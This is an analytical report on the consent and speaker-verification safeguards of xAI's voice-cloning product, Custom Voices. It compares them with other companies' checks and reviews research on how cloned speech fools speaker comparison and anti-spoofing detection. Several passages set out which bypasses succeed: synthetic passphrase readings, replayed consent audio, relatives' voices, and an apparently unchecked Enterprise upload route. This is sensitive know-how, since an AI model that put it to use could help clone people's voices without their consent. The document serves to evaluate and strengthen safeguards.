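A new random phrase stops nearly all replayed recordings, unless the person has just read that phrase aloud at someone's request. It doesn't stop synthetic speech, because a speech generator can produce any words, including ones that appeared seconds earlier. Requiring a microphone doesn't solve this, because a microphone records any sound that reaches it, including generated speech played through a loudspeaker.

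### How similar checks did in tests

The fullest test of such checks is Consumer Reports' March 2025 assessment of six companies, which did not include xAI. Brookman (2025), the organisation's director of technology policy, described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The researchers chose companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards differed. With each tool, they tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio, which is all a stranger would have.

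They succeeded easily with the four products that relied on self-attestation: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. All but ElevenLabs were free, according to NBC Miami.

Resemble AI required customers to record the audio in real time. The researchers got around this by playing a recording of the employee, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. One likely reason is that a recording of a loudspeaker picks up the sound of the loudspeaker and the room, and a cloning system may copy both.

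Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. NBC judged this the only "somewhat effective" safeguard of the six, since the statement is hard to fake without another cloning service. Consumer Reports noted that faking it with such a service would be easy. NBC counted five companies with safeguards that were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports counted four that failed to take basic steps. The counts differ because only NBC included Resemble AI.

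Brookman told the senators that both Resemble AI and Descript made customers speak a specific phrase, but the press reports mention set words only for Descript. If only Descript set the words, Resemble AI's result shows that old recordings can still be used when a company requires live recording but doesn't specify what to say, because the recordings don't have to match a script.

The test involved one employee's voice and did not measure error rates. One success shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* quotes Consumer Reports' view of the measures taken by Resemble AI and Descript, that "imperfect safeguards are better than none".

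The companies may have changed their products since then. Speechify, for one, now shows customers a script to read. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, reports that when testers played a recorded clip with different words, Speechify accepted it. The complaint argues for enforcement and is not a neutral assessment, but this result is easy to interpret. According to the testers, Speechify checked neither the words nor whether a live person was speaking. The complaint calls the script deceptive because customers would assume that it protected someone. If xAI's word check works as the company describes, it would have rejected the same clip.

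Two older tests included products that did check the words. Journalists tried eight services in June 2024 for Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, including five that Consumer Reports tested later. Most required only an account, an audio sample and a ticked box. Descript and Veed made users read a script and transcribed the recording to check the words, which is also xAI's first step. This kept out clips from the internet, but both services accepted speech that the journalists had generated with another cloning tool. A month earlier, Michigan Public (2024) had reported the same outcome from researchers who tried Descript, Veed and Invideo AI.

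Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, called this "an unrealistic use case". He told Proof News that anyone who can generate the script in the target's voice already has a clone, and so has no reason to make another on a service that requires registration. This is a fair point about many crimes, such as a phone scam that needs only a 20-second plea for money.

Anyone who can fake the reading with a cloned voice already has a clone, but that is a weaker defence of Custom Voices than of Veed. At Veed, the script reading was the sample, so a clone made from a faked reading would have been a copy of a copy. xAI makes its clone from a separate reference recording, so the clone can sound better than the passphrase clip. xAI also sells a voice agent that can hold a conversation with a caller, which a crude cloning tool may lack. A person with a poor clone could therefore still want a better one from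 xAI.

### How much speaker comparison adds

Hugging Face's gate has the same first step as Custom Voices but asks for a longer, more explicit phrase. For each session, a language model writes the consent statement and a second sentence about an everyday subject, such as food or weather, so that the recording covers varied vowels and consonants. One published example begins "I give my consent to use my voice for generating audio" and ends with a remark about the bright, calm morning.

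In Hugging Face's demonstration, the model then makes the clone from that same recording, so a user can't record consent in one voice and then supply someone else's voice to be cloned. xAI's use of a separate reference recording makes that possible, which is part of the reason Custom Voices needs to check that both recordings have the same speaker. The reference recording can contain up to two minutes of natural speech, which should produce a more expressive clone than a couple of sentences read from a screen.

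Hugging Face also describes a version where the speaker consents to the use of other files, such as recordings already online. In that version, one person could read the consent statement while the files contain another person's voice. Custom Voices would have the same weakness without the comparison.

The table shows what should happen in Custom Voices when the reference recording is of someone who has not agreed to be cloned, assuming that the phrase is new and random and that both steps work as xAI describes.

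| Audio supplied as the passphrase | Word check | Speaker comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An old recording of that person | Refuses | Not reached |
| Someone else reading the phrase | Accepts | Refuses |
| Synthetic speech in an unrelated voice | Accepts | Refuses |
| Synthetic speech in that person's voice | Accepts | Accepts if the imitation is close enough |
| That person, unaware of the purpose | Accepts | Accepts |

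Speaker comparison guards against someone else reading the phrase and against synthetic speech in an unrelated voice. Those are probably the most common ways a casual user would try to get past a check of the words alone, so the comparison is worth having.

The comparison is much less effective against synthetic speech in the target's voice, the weakness Hugging Face concedes in its own design. It measures whether two recordings sound like the same speaker, and cloning software is designed to make new speech sound like a given speaker. As clones improve, their scores should tend to rise toward those of genuine recordings, making it harder to set a threshold that rejects clones but accepts honest users.

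Besides speaker comparison, Hugging Face says a system could add checks on where the audio came from and data showing that a device captured it live. These would test more directly whether the speaker is present, because they concern the source of the sound rather than its resemblance to another recording. xAI mentions neither in its announcement or documentation.

### Whether the wording expresses consent

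A speaker learns from the passphrase that someone is about to clone her voice only if the wording makes that clear, and neither of xAI's published examples does.

"My voice is my key" sounds like a login phrase, and the six nouns on the later page have no meaning as a group. Neither phrase names xAI or refers to any later use. OpenAI, by contrast, has the speaker read a set consent phrase. Consumer Reports counts a script "indicating consent to have their voice cloned" among the most basic precautions a company can take, and xAI's published examples don't meet that standard.

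The live console may use different words from the mock-ups. SpaceXSI's documentation, updated in October 2026, includes recording advice as specific as using a pop filter, but not the wording of the passphrase or any mention of a consent statement. xAI may well explain the cloning on the screen around the phrase, but someone who is only handed the words to read may not see that explanation.

xAI can reasonably answer that for many users the wording doesn't matter. A podcaster who opens a developer account, chooses to create a custom voice and records herself for a minute has made her intention clear before she reads anything. Making her say "I consent" would add little.

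That answer works only when the customer and the speaker are the same person. They may well be different people when the voice is for a game character. An actor who comes in to record the character's lines might read a phrase off a producer's laptop and then go on to the script.

When a customer submits the voice of someone like the actor, it promises under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses that, "to the best of its knowledge", it has obtained every consent needed for the material. It is also solely responsible for obtaining consent to submit personal data. Its employees and contractors may use the service on its behalf. The agreement does not require the person whose voice the customer submits to sign anything.

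These clauses cover documents, images and code as well as voices, and similar terms are common in business contracts, so they don't show that xAI doubts its own check. But under them, when the speaker is not the customer, xAI relies on the customer's word that the speaker consented, much as a tick-box service does. Lovo's terms in 2024 were stricter, requiring written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a customer cloned. But Proof News found no sign that Lovo verified this consent, and the form for the voice owner's contact details was optional.

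The wording of the phrase also matters in a later dispute. Hugging Face values its gate partly because it leaves an auditable record. If an actor denied having agreed, a recording of her consenting to the use of her voice with a named model would be useful evidence, though not conclusive, since somebody could have generated it. A recording of her reading six nouns would not show that she had agreed. Even that clip may be hard to obtain, because xAI's documentation explains how customers can download the reference recording but not how to retrieve the recording of the passphrase.

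### Speakers who are tricked or pressured

A developer who commented on Hugging Face's proposal had received several suspicious requests from near-strangers in the open-source community for seemingly random recordings of their voice. The developer warned that someone who didn't know about voice cloning might agree and have their voice used in a scam. Another commenter compared "Can you say something for my ringtone?" to asking for a social security number, and thought that a request to read a consent statement aloud would be much harder to disguise.

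The second commenter has identified the main advantage of consent wording over a random phrase, which is that it warns the speaker. Both can show that the audio is new, but six nouns or a sentence about a key could easily pass as part of a sound check or a word game. A sentence agreeing to voice cloning gives the speaker a reason to stop and ask what is going on while she can still prevent the clone by staying silent.

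The warning works only for people who understand it. A child could read the sentence correctly without knowing what a voice model is, and so could a man with dementia if a relative showed him the text. Speech-to-text software would produce the same transcript for them as for someone who understood the warning.

The phrase also does little for people who understand what they are agreeing to but feel unable to refuse. If a call centre tells its staff to record their voices for an automated phone line, an employee who worries about her job may read any sentence her manager gives her. The recording would then show that she knew about the clone, but no wording could make it show whether she was free to refuse. It might also make it harder for her to object afterwards.

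Tim Friedlander, the president of the National Association of Voice Actors, told Proof News that "really what we want is informed consent". He also wanted verification that the speaker has authorised a particular website to receive the recording. Of the eight services in that test, only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, came close to this standard. It asked customers what the clone was for and whose voice they wanted, and required a signed agreement before starting. Such an agreement can specify the uses and the payment, and gives the actor time to consult someone. But it is slow and potentially expensive, so it poorly suits a product advertised as delivering a finished voice in under two minutes.

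xAI could adopt Hugging Face's wording without giving up that speed. A 20-word phrase, the length Hugging Face recommends, takes about eight seconds to read at 150 words a minute, compared with about two seconds for "My voice is my key". There would be room for a statement of consent and a few random words, and the speaker comparison would have about four times as much speech to work with.

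## How reliably software can tell voices, and clones, apart

A longer phrase would help because speaker comparison is least reliable on short clips. The comparison has to catch impostors who submit someone else's recording and either read the phrase in their own voice or use synthetic speech that imitates the person in the recording. In published tests, current software rejects nearly all strangers who use their own voices but accepts many clones. This evidence comes from other systems, and some of it is more relevant to Custom Voices than the rest.

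### Strangers on the standard test

Most researchers test speaker-comparison software on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. They use the same fixed lists of paired recordings, so their equal error rates are roughly comparable. Unlike the original list, the hard list requires both speakers in a pair to have the same gender and nationality.

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system with an equal error rate of 0.14% on the original list. Borodin and colleagues, using four-second clips, reached 0.35% on the original list and 1.06% on the hard one. At 1.06%, the software accepts about one in 95 pairs of clips from different speakers. The hard list better indicates how the check would treat a woman who tries to clone a colleague of similar background. A man who tries to clone a film actress by reading the phrase himself would be easier to detect.

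An equal error rate gives little idea of how many genuine speakers a strict threshold would refuse. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) reports that a standard network, tested on the hard list, refused 13.4% of same-speaker pairs when its threshold accepted one different-speaker pair in 1,000, and 27.9% when it accepted one in 10,000. Newer networks should do better, but a threshold strict enough that strangers very rarely passed would probably still make a good many honest xAI users try again.

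### Why a few seconds of speech are harder to compare

*FineSpeaker* (2026) shows how fast errors increase as clips get shorter. The table gives equal error rates for its system and for ECAPA-TDNN, an older network that many researchers still use as a baseline.

| Clip length | *FineSpeaker*, original list | *FineSpeaker*, hard list | ECAPA-TDNN, original list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 0.67% | 1.63% | 0.98% |
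| 2 seconds | 1.73% | 3.32% | 2.88% |
| 1 second | 3.84% | 6.39% | 7.41% |
| 0.5 seconds | 9.12% | 12.67% | 18.61% |

On two-second recordings, about the length of "My voice is my key", the newer system makes two to three times as many errors as on full recordings.

One reason, as *PhiNet* (2026) points out, is that a short clip contains fewer different speech sounds. A short clip also makes it harder to separate the speaker from the words, because the features that the network measures at any moment depend on both who is talking and which sound they are making. The effects of individual sounds largely average out over a minute of speech, leaving mostly the speaker's characteristics, but five short words are too few for that to happen.

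A simplified calculation shows how much each recording contributes. Suppose that the words add a random deviation with variance σ² to each second of speech, and that the deviations are independent. The average over *m* seconds then has a variance of σ²/*m*. If the software compares it with the average over *n* seconds from the same speaker, the mismatch caused by the words alone has a variance of:

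σ² × (1/*m* + 1/*n*)

For two clips of two seconds each, this comes to σ². Replacing one with a 120-second reference recording reduces it to about 0.51σ². Nearly all of what remains comes from the two-second phrase, so an even longer reference recording would barely help, but an eight-second phrase would reduce the figure to about 0.13σ². These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring moments of speech are not really independent and networks do more than take a plain average.

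*DAME* (2026) tested pairs in which one clip was much shorter than the other. A standard network had an equal error rate of 1.02% when both clips were full recordings, but 4.33% when it compared five seconds of speech with one second.

Developers can train a network for short speech, though this sometimes makes it less accurate on longer speech. In *Beyond Short Segments*, a baseline system's equal error rate rose from 2.4% on three-second clips to 18.4% on one-second clips. An adapted version cut the one-second rate to 8.3% but did worse than the baseline at three seconds. xAI knows roughly how long its phrase takes to read, so it could train for that length.

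### Microphones, noise and old recordings

Software does somewhat better on VoxCeleb1 than in more difficult conditions. Shangguan and colleagues tested 18 publicly available systems on more than nine million pairs of recordings, sorted into 11 kinds of condition. The best system's equal error rate averaged 9.96%, even though it uses the same underlying speech model as the system with the 0.14% result. The average across all 18 systems was between 15% and 18% each for different devices, short clips, distant microphones and overlapping speakers, and 27% when the two recordings came from different genres of media. The researchers caution that each group mixes several difficulties, so the figure for "device" doesn't measure only the effect of changing microphones.

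Training helps software tell voices apart in noisy recordings. Borodin and colleagues degraded the original VoxCeleb1 recordings in 26 ways, including compression and added noise. On the degraded recordings, the public version of their network had an equal error rate of 7.2%, and their retrained version had 2.0%.

Voices also change over time. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) compared people's earliest recordings with later ones. A recent network's equal error rate was 3.3% for recordings at most a day apart and 6.4% for recordings at least a year apart.

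Most of these problems should be rare in the console if people make both recordings in one sitting. They matter more if xAI accepts uploaded files, as its later product page suggests. A podcaster might upload a compressed studio recording from two years ago and then read the phrase into a laptop. Such differences tend to lower the scores of genuine pairs, so the check refuses more honest users. If xAI then responds to complaints by lowering the threshold, impostors can pass more easily.

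### Relatives and impressionists

Average error rates for strangers also understate how often software confuses people with very similar voices, such as relatives. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, tested three networks on recordings of celebrities and their relatives. The best had an equal error rate of 5.26% when the different-speaker pairs were unrelated and 9.83% when they were family. Two sisters or two brothers were harder to tell apart than a brother and sister. Both error rates are high by VoxCeleb1 standards, probably partly because the researchers matched pairs to reduce differences in factors such as age and recording quality.

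Relatives made up only 3.4% of the different-speaker pairs, so the overall rate was 5.41%, barely higher than the rate for strangers. If xAI published a single error rate, it could also hide a higher rate for relatives. A sister is also more likely than a stranger to have a good recording of the person whose voice she wants to clone.

Identical twins' voices are especially hard for software to tell apart. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) describes an earlier study of 49 pairs, in which the equal error rate on short utterances was 2.8% overall but 10.5% for twins.

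Imitating someone's voice seems to help fool software less than one might expect. Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019), in *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, chose celebrities whose voices were already close to those of six volunteers and had the volunteers imitate them. In general, the imitation did not bring the scores closer to the target's. Professional impersonators may be more of a risk. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) reviews a study in which two professional impersonators of politicians increased a system's errors, and another in which impersonators raised their average scores but never scored higher than the real speaker. A good impressionist can persuade an audience by copying rhythm, catchphrases and accent, but still has their own throat and mouth. All these systems are at least seven years old,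 and the samples are very small.

Strangers' voices are the easiest for every network in these tests to tell apart. Whichever one xAI uses, its check very probably refuses most people who read the phrase themselves and submit a stranger's voice, if the threshold is sensible. A brother or twin of the voice's owner has a better chance of passing, and so does anyone with unlimited attempts.

### What happens when the voice is a clone

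The largest test of clones against speaker comparison is in *From One Stolen Utterance*, which Wang, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. They used five cloning techniques to imitate 7,200 speakers, each from a single recording of under 15 seconds. They then tried about 470,000 cloned clips on eight voice authentication systems. The table shows the share of clips from the most successful technique that each system accepted.

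| System | Clones accepted |
|---|---|
| ResNet, open source | 96.6% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, open source | 91.4% |
| Resemblyzer, open source | 86.4% |
| iFLYTEK, a commercial service | 81.1% |
| A national bank's app | 45.4% |
| WeChat login | 30.0% |
| Amazon Echo, recognising its user | 100% |
| Alibaba TmallGenie, recognising its user | 100% |

On the open-source systems, the rates ranged from 3.9% to 96.6%, depending on the technique. Systems that generate speech from text did much better than those that convert one person's speech into another's voice, which stayed below 50%.

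The bank's app is the most useful comparison for Custom Voices. It requires a new random sequence of digits at each verification, but it still accepted almost half of the clones from one technique. The bank also used other forms of authentication, which the researchers did not try to bypass. The tests of the bank, WeChat and the smart speakers involved only 18 volunteers, so those figures are much less precise than the others.

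In the same experiment, repeated tries raised the success rate, but by less than they would have if each try were independent. At the bank's 45.4% acceptance rate, independent tries would have got at least one clone accepted for about 84% of victims within three tries, but the actual figure was 69%. At WeChat, the technique with a 30% acceptance rate succeeded against 57% of victims within ten tries, compared with the 97% expected from independent tries. Evidently, some people's voices clone badly and keep failing, while clones of other voices are accepted almost at once.

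The study also included 30 human listeners, who knew that some of the clips were fake. They labelled 68% of the ElevenLabs clones and 69% of the real recordings as genuine.

Voice authentication software can accept many clones even when its threshold is strict. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a system's threshold so that it would wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of voices from different people. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source tools, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The system accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the tool.

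Hong and colleagues describe this as a failure of commercial speaker verification, but they tested an ECAPA-TDNN network that they had trained themselves on VoxCeleb. Its training speech was mostly English, so it may have been worse than usual at telling Mandarin speakers apart, which would make the clones look more successful. Twenty minutes of speech is also far more than many people have online. Even so, the gap between one in 10,000 and 43% is too wide for these details to explain much of it, so a low error rate for strangers is no guide to how a system handles clones.

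### How close clones come to the original

Clones tend to score lower than real recordings of the same person. In Hong and colleagues' test, the clones' average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the tool, while two real recordings of the same person typically score from 0.6 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so a higher threshold would refuse more clones but also more honest users.

Gerstner provides the best evidence that the difference is useful. She took an ordinary speaker comparison network, trained without synthetic speech, and used its similarity scores to tell real recordings of a person from fakes. In a collection of celebrity deepfakes, a randomly chosen real clip scored higher than a randomly chosen fake 91% of the time. In a collection of 46 people from video calls, the figure was 98%. For each person in the video calls, she had about two minutes of trusted speech,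 comparable to a full-length reference recording. A different network, ECAPA-TDNN, reached only 79% on the celebrity collection, so a company's choice of network makes a big difference.

*Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect lower scores. The researchers cloned the voices of 86 non-native English speakers with three popular tools, including ElevenLabs. Listeners judged the clones warmer, more authoritative and more like native speakers than the originals. The clones also sounded more like one another. A simple program the researchers trained to recognise 43 of the speakers was right 85% of the time on real recordings but only 53% of the time on clones.

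That drop does not show that clones would fail a voice check. The program learned from clones and had to identify which clone was which, using basic measurements such as loudness and the spread of frequencies. A voice check compares a clone with a real recording and tests only whether the two are similar enough. Zhou and colleagues show that similarity to the original fell over 50 rounds in which they cloned each clone again, but they report that a single round at the tools' default settings already gives high similarity between clone and source. Their findings make lower scores plausible, perhaps especially for people with strong accents, but they did not test whether clones would fall below a verification threshold.

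Roegner, Werner and Braun ran a small but more direct test at Trier University, described in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?* They made 60 clones of one German speaker's voice, half with a commercial tool and half with an open-source one, and ran them through Phonexia Voice Inspector, a forensic program for comparing voices. The program correctly judged the speakers to be different in 81% of the 300 comparisons.

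The average combines very different results, which depended on how the researchers used the program. When it compared each clone with one genuine sample at a time, it rejected all the commercial clones and 90% of the open-source ones. When the researchers combined four genuine samples into one model of the speaker, it rejected half of the commercial clones and none of the open-source ones. Combining the samples may have averaged out the peculiarities of each recording, making the model more general and easier to match. If so, a two-minute reference recording might behave more like the combined samples than like a single one. The test included only one speaker, so it can't settle this.

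### Professional voice actors

Software has trouble telling voice actors apart even without clones. For *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected 63 hours of samples from 1,168 Japanese voice actors. On clips of three to four seconds, three widely used networks had equal error rates between 12% and 16%, compared with around 1% or less on VoxCeleb1. A network trained on Japanese voice actors lowered the error rate to 7.7%.

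Kato finds two causes. Trained voices are more alike than those of the general public, so recordings of different people score higher. Each actor also performs in many styles, so recordings of the same person score lower. The range of styles appears to be the bigger factor. Kato cites an experiment in which ten actresses each performed five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.6% when both clips were in the same style and 25.1% when they weren't.

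This matters for Custom Voices because xAI suggests using it for game characters. An actress who records two minutes in a goblin voice and then reads the passphrase in her normal voice may well fail the check, even though both recordings are of her. She could probably fix this by reading the passphrase in the goblin voice, but she would need to know to do that.

Kato is mainly concerned with a different use of the same software, identifying which actor a suspicious clip imitates. A fixed threshold led to both missed clones and false matches. With a general English-trained network, the system missed 32% of the clones of actors in the database because they fell below the threshold. About half the clones of people outside the database were wrongly matched to an actor in it.

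Neither number transfers directly to xAI. Missing a clone is bad for an actor who wants to prove that someone copied her, but in Custom Voices the same low score would make the check refuse the clone, which is what xAI wants. The other 68% of clones, which the software did match to the actor, are more worrying for xAI. The high rate of false matches comes largely from the number of comparisons, and xAI makes only one per attempt. With a thousand actors in the database and independent comparisons, a false match rate of only 0.07% per comparison would be enough for half of all clips to match somebody.

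### How much of this applies to Custom Voices

The exact acceptance rates depend on the network, the threshold and the cloning tool, so they don't carry over to other systems. Other systems probably share the underlying weakness, though, because developers normally train these networks only on real speech, so they aren't trained to detect imitations. Roegner and colleagues suggest adding synthetic speech to the training data. xAI has plenty of synthetic speech and may have done this already.

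Custom Voices also differs from the systems in these tests in two ways that could help an impostor. The impostor must already have a recording of the target, because xAI makes the clone from it, and that recording may be much longer than the 15 seconds to which Wang and colleagues limited themselves. The passphrase is short, so the software has little speech in which to find a discrepancy.

But xAI can probably set a higher threshold than a bank can. A bank's customer may call with a cold, on a new phone, three years after enrolling, while a console user can make both recordings within minutes. In Kato's data, the best combination of networks picked the wrong actor 2.6% of the time, but 13% when the matching clip had to come from a different recording. A threshold set for people who record everything in one sitting could therefore reject many clones that a bank's threshold would accept. xAI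 loses that advantage if it also has to accept uploaded files recorded in other years and on other microphones.

### What anti-spoofing detection would add

Anti-spoofing detection looks for traces that speech generators and loudspeakers leave in audio, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. It complements speaker comparison, which can reject a stranger reading the phrase even though the speech is human. A good clone may pass speaker comparison because the voice matches, but anti-spoofing detection may still catch it if the generator left detectable traces.

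If a clip has to pass both a speaker comparison and a clone detector, and the two make mistakes independently, the chance of accepting a clone is the product of their separate chances. Hong and colleagues' speaker comparison accepted 83% of the clones from the most successful tool. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% when tested on the generators it was trained on. Together, the two would accept about 0.7% of those clones.

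The detector did far worse on unfamiliar generators. When Hong and colleagues tested it on speech from eight newer systems, its equal error rate rose to 24.8%. At that rate, the combination would accept about 21% of the clones, and the detector would also refuse a quarter of honest users. The test used only 326 clips, and the 21% estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the two programs make errors independently, and a very realistic clone may fool both. The error rate rose because the detector, like many others, had learned the particular flaws of the generators in its training data, and newer generators have different flaws.

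Other recent results are similar. Wang and colleagues found equal error rates above 16% for the detectors they tried, and *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) concludes that such detectors remain unreliable in practice because real conditions differ from those developers prepared them for. Background noise alone raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.2%. Unlike the problem of new generators, this one was fairly simple to fix. Training the detector with added noise reduced its error rate on noisy clips to 2.6%.

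xAI has one advantage here. It can produce as much speech as it likes from its own generator, so it could train a detector on exactly that speech and would probably get results close to the good ones. That would make it hard to pass the check with a Grok voice, but it would help much less with clones from other companies' tools, which can change without xAI knowing.

For systems that trace clones back to actors, Kato recommends an anti-spoofing step, a network trained on the right kind of voices, and the option of referring a case to a person. Human review of every voice would not fit a product that delivers a clone in under two minutes, but xAI could reserve it for borderline scores, where the software may struggle to tell an actor's own goblin voice from a good clone.

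## Which routes to a cloned voice are checked, at xAI and at other companies

Error rates only matter for voices that go through the check. SpaceXSI says in its launch announcement that "every custom voice goes through a two-stage verification process" before the company creates it. But Enterprise customers can create voices from a program instead of the console, and the request that xAI documents for this has no field for a passphrase.

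### What an Enterprise customer sends

SpaceXSI's developer documentation lists nine fields that a program can send when it creates a voice. Only the audio file is required. The other eight are labels for the voice, such as a name, an accent, or a tone like "warm" or "calm". There is no field for a second recording, the speaker's name or a record of consent.

If the request succeeds, xAI returns the finished voice's identifier, which the sample code uses to generate speech in the next command. The reply also repeats the labels and gives the creation time, but has no field showing whether anyone has verified the voice.

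xAI's list of errors covers exactly these requests but includes no error for a wrong phrase or a mismatched speaker. This is stronger evidence here than it was for the console that xAI doesn't check for either. If xAI did compare speakers at this point, customers' programs would need a signal that the comparison had failed, so that the customer could ask the speaker to try again.

The request has looked like this since the launch. In a copy of the documentation from around 1 May 2026, SpaceXSI already marked only the file as mandatory. A copy from 28 June, Tech Dev Notes' *pages/developers/model-capabilities/audio/custom-voices.md*, has the same nine fields. xAI edited other parts of the page after the launch. By 15 October, for example, it had changed the name "Voice Agent API" to "Speech to Speech API".

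The Enterprise route also conflicts with xAI's statement that users cannot clone a voice from an existing recording, because any file that a program uploads already exists. SpaceXSI accepts MP3 files as well as MP4 and MKV, which people mostly use for video, so a saved television interview could be in a suitable format. The documentation has no rule about when or why someone made the recording.

### Possible explanations

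xAI may check the uploads without documenting it. The same page does not mention the passphrase for the console either, although the announcement shows the console asking for one, so xAI evidently doesn't use this page to describe its safeguards. xAI also has a separate reference page for its voice API, which appears in Tech Dev Notes' list of the company's documents and could contain requirements that the guide omits.

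The documented request alone is not enough for the check that xAI announced, because comparing speakers takes two recordings and the request contains only one. xAI could have the speaker read a passphrase in the console beforehand and compare that recording with files the same team uploads later. It could also check the single file in other ways, such as refusing voices that resemble those on a list of famous people. That would protect a film star but not a support agent, and it would not be the two-stage process xAI announced.

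Alternatively, xAI may check customers instead of recordings. A team needs an Enterprise contract and has to contact xAI before its programs can create voices. Staff could then ask whose voices the customer wants to clone and whether those people have signed releases. This would probably keep out most anonymous fraudsters.

Vetting would do less to prevent misuse inside a legitimate company. Suppose xAI approves a game studio that has signed releases from all its actors, and six months later a producer uploads a clip of an actor who turned down a part. The request would look like all the studio's earlier ones, because it includes an API key, which works like a password and identifies the customer, but nothing that identifies the speaker.

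Finally, there may be no check on this route. The announcement describes making a voice only in the console, and it may have been written with only the console in mind. In that case, "every custom voice" is wrong, and Enterprise uploads are protected only by whatever the customer has promised in its contract.

The documents don't show which of these explanations is right. An undocumented check would involve the most machinery that xAI has never mentioned, but this is only a mild reason to doubt it, since companies often keep security measures private. The documentation would be the same whether xAI relied on vetting or had no check at all. xAI could settle the question by stating what it does. An Enterprise customer could also learn a good deal by uploading a recording of a willing employee and seeing whether she is asked to read a phrase.

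The risk is lower because only enterprise customers can use this route. They have signed a contract, pay for the service and are known to xAI, so they are unlikely to include a teenager who wants to clone a teacher's voice for a prank. The more likely victims are people a business already has recordings of, such as former employees, freelance narrators and actors.

### What customers promise xAI

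xAI's business terms of 12 May 2026, which the company has since replaced, dealt with voices directly. In them, SpaceXSI barred customers from violating other people's rights "to control the use of their name, likeness, image, and voice", and from using the service to deceive or impersonate anyone. In this version, the customer's promise to have obtained every necessary consent was unconditional, while a separate promise, that the material violated nobody's rights, extended only to what the customer knew.

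The producer who uploads the clip of the actor would therefore put the studio in breach of its contract. xAI reserved the right to monitor accounts and close them immediately, but to act on this breach it would first have to find out that the actor had not agreed. It would have little reason to ask about one more audio file from an approved studio.

SpaceXSI's broader *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August and covers everyone from consumers to large businesses. It prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person" and violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity, which is roughly a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. It does not mention voices or cloning. Several of its examples in this area concern images, including undressing people and depicting them in pornography.

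This leaves some cases unclear. For example, a shop might clone a former employee's voice without asking her and use it to read out the opening hours, with a notice that the voice is synthetic. The notice makes it hard to call this deceptive impersonation. The shop may still have violated her right of publicity, depending on the law where she lives. The May terms are easier to apply, because they name the voice as something a person has a right to control.

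The May terms also allowed customers to build xAI's services into products for their own users. SpaceXSI made the customer solely responsible for the legality of everything those users uploaded, and stated that the users had no direct contract with xAI. If a greeting-card app used the Enterprise route to let people send messages in a friend's voice, any check on whether the friend had agreed might be left to the app's maker. xAI could object to an app whose main business was cloning, since the terms prohibited products that competed with its own.

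Two other clauses may help explain why outsiders have not tested the check. The May terms barred customers from using tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" the services. The acceptable use policy forbids circumventing safeguards, except by official red team members and people with xAI's written consent. A researcher who opened a business account to measure how often the check accepts the wrong speaker could lose the account, even if every volunteer had agreed to take part. xAI could remove this obstacle by giving researchers permission.

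### OpenAI's consent recording

xAI's documented request lacks a field for consent, but this is not a technical necessity. OpenAI also has customers create voices by sending files from a program, and it builds the consent into the request.

OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team. Once it has approved a customer, the process has two steps:

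1. The speaker records a set sentence, and the customer uploads the recording. OpenAI returns an identifier for it.
2. The customer sends a second request with a sample of the voice and the identifier of the consent recording. OpenAI rejects the request if the speakers don't match.

A customer that skips the first step doesn't have the identifier needed for the second. OpenAI therefore combines vetting with a technical check.

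In the English sentence, which begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent", the speaker agrees to let OpenAI use the voice to make a synthetic voice model. OpenAI provides translations in 15 other languages. An actor who reads the sentence learns that the voice will be cloned, which xAI's published passphrases don't mention. The sentence is also 21 words long, so it provides more speech for the speaker comparison.

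Honest speakers may be more likely to fail the check with the longer sentence. OpenAI warns that any departure from the script will cause a failure. If speech-to-text software got 1% of words wrong, and its mistakes were independent, it would transcribe all 21 words correctly with a probability of 0.99²¹, or about 81%, so nearly one perfect reading in five would fail. With a five-word phrase, about one in 20 would fail. OpenAI may tolerate small transcription errors in practice, and an honest speaker can always read the sentence again.

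A bigger weakness is that the sentence is public and the same for everybody. The customer uploads the recording as a file, and the instructions set no limit on its age. If an actor recorded the sentence for one studio, any other OpenAI customer who obtained a copy would have a recording with the right words. OpenAI refuses a consent identifier that belongs to a different project, but that does not stop someone from uploading the same audio again.

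One consent recording can also be used for several clones. OpenAI allows this so that an actor who needs several attempts at a good sample doesn't have to repeat the consent sentence each time. But the sentence isn't specific to a particular sample, customer or use, so her original reading would still match if a studio made a new clone from her later recordings.

According to OpenAI's *Create voice consent*, the form for uploading the recording has fields for a language, a label and the audio file, but not for an identity document. Like xAI's check, OpenAI's can therefore show that two recordings have the same speaker, but not who that speaker is.

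### Google's voice replication

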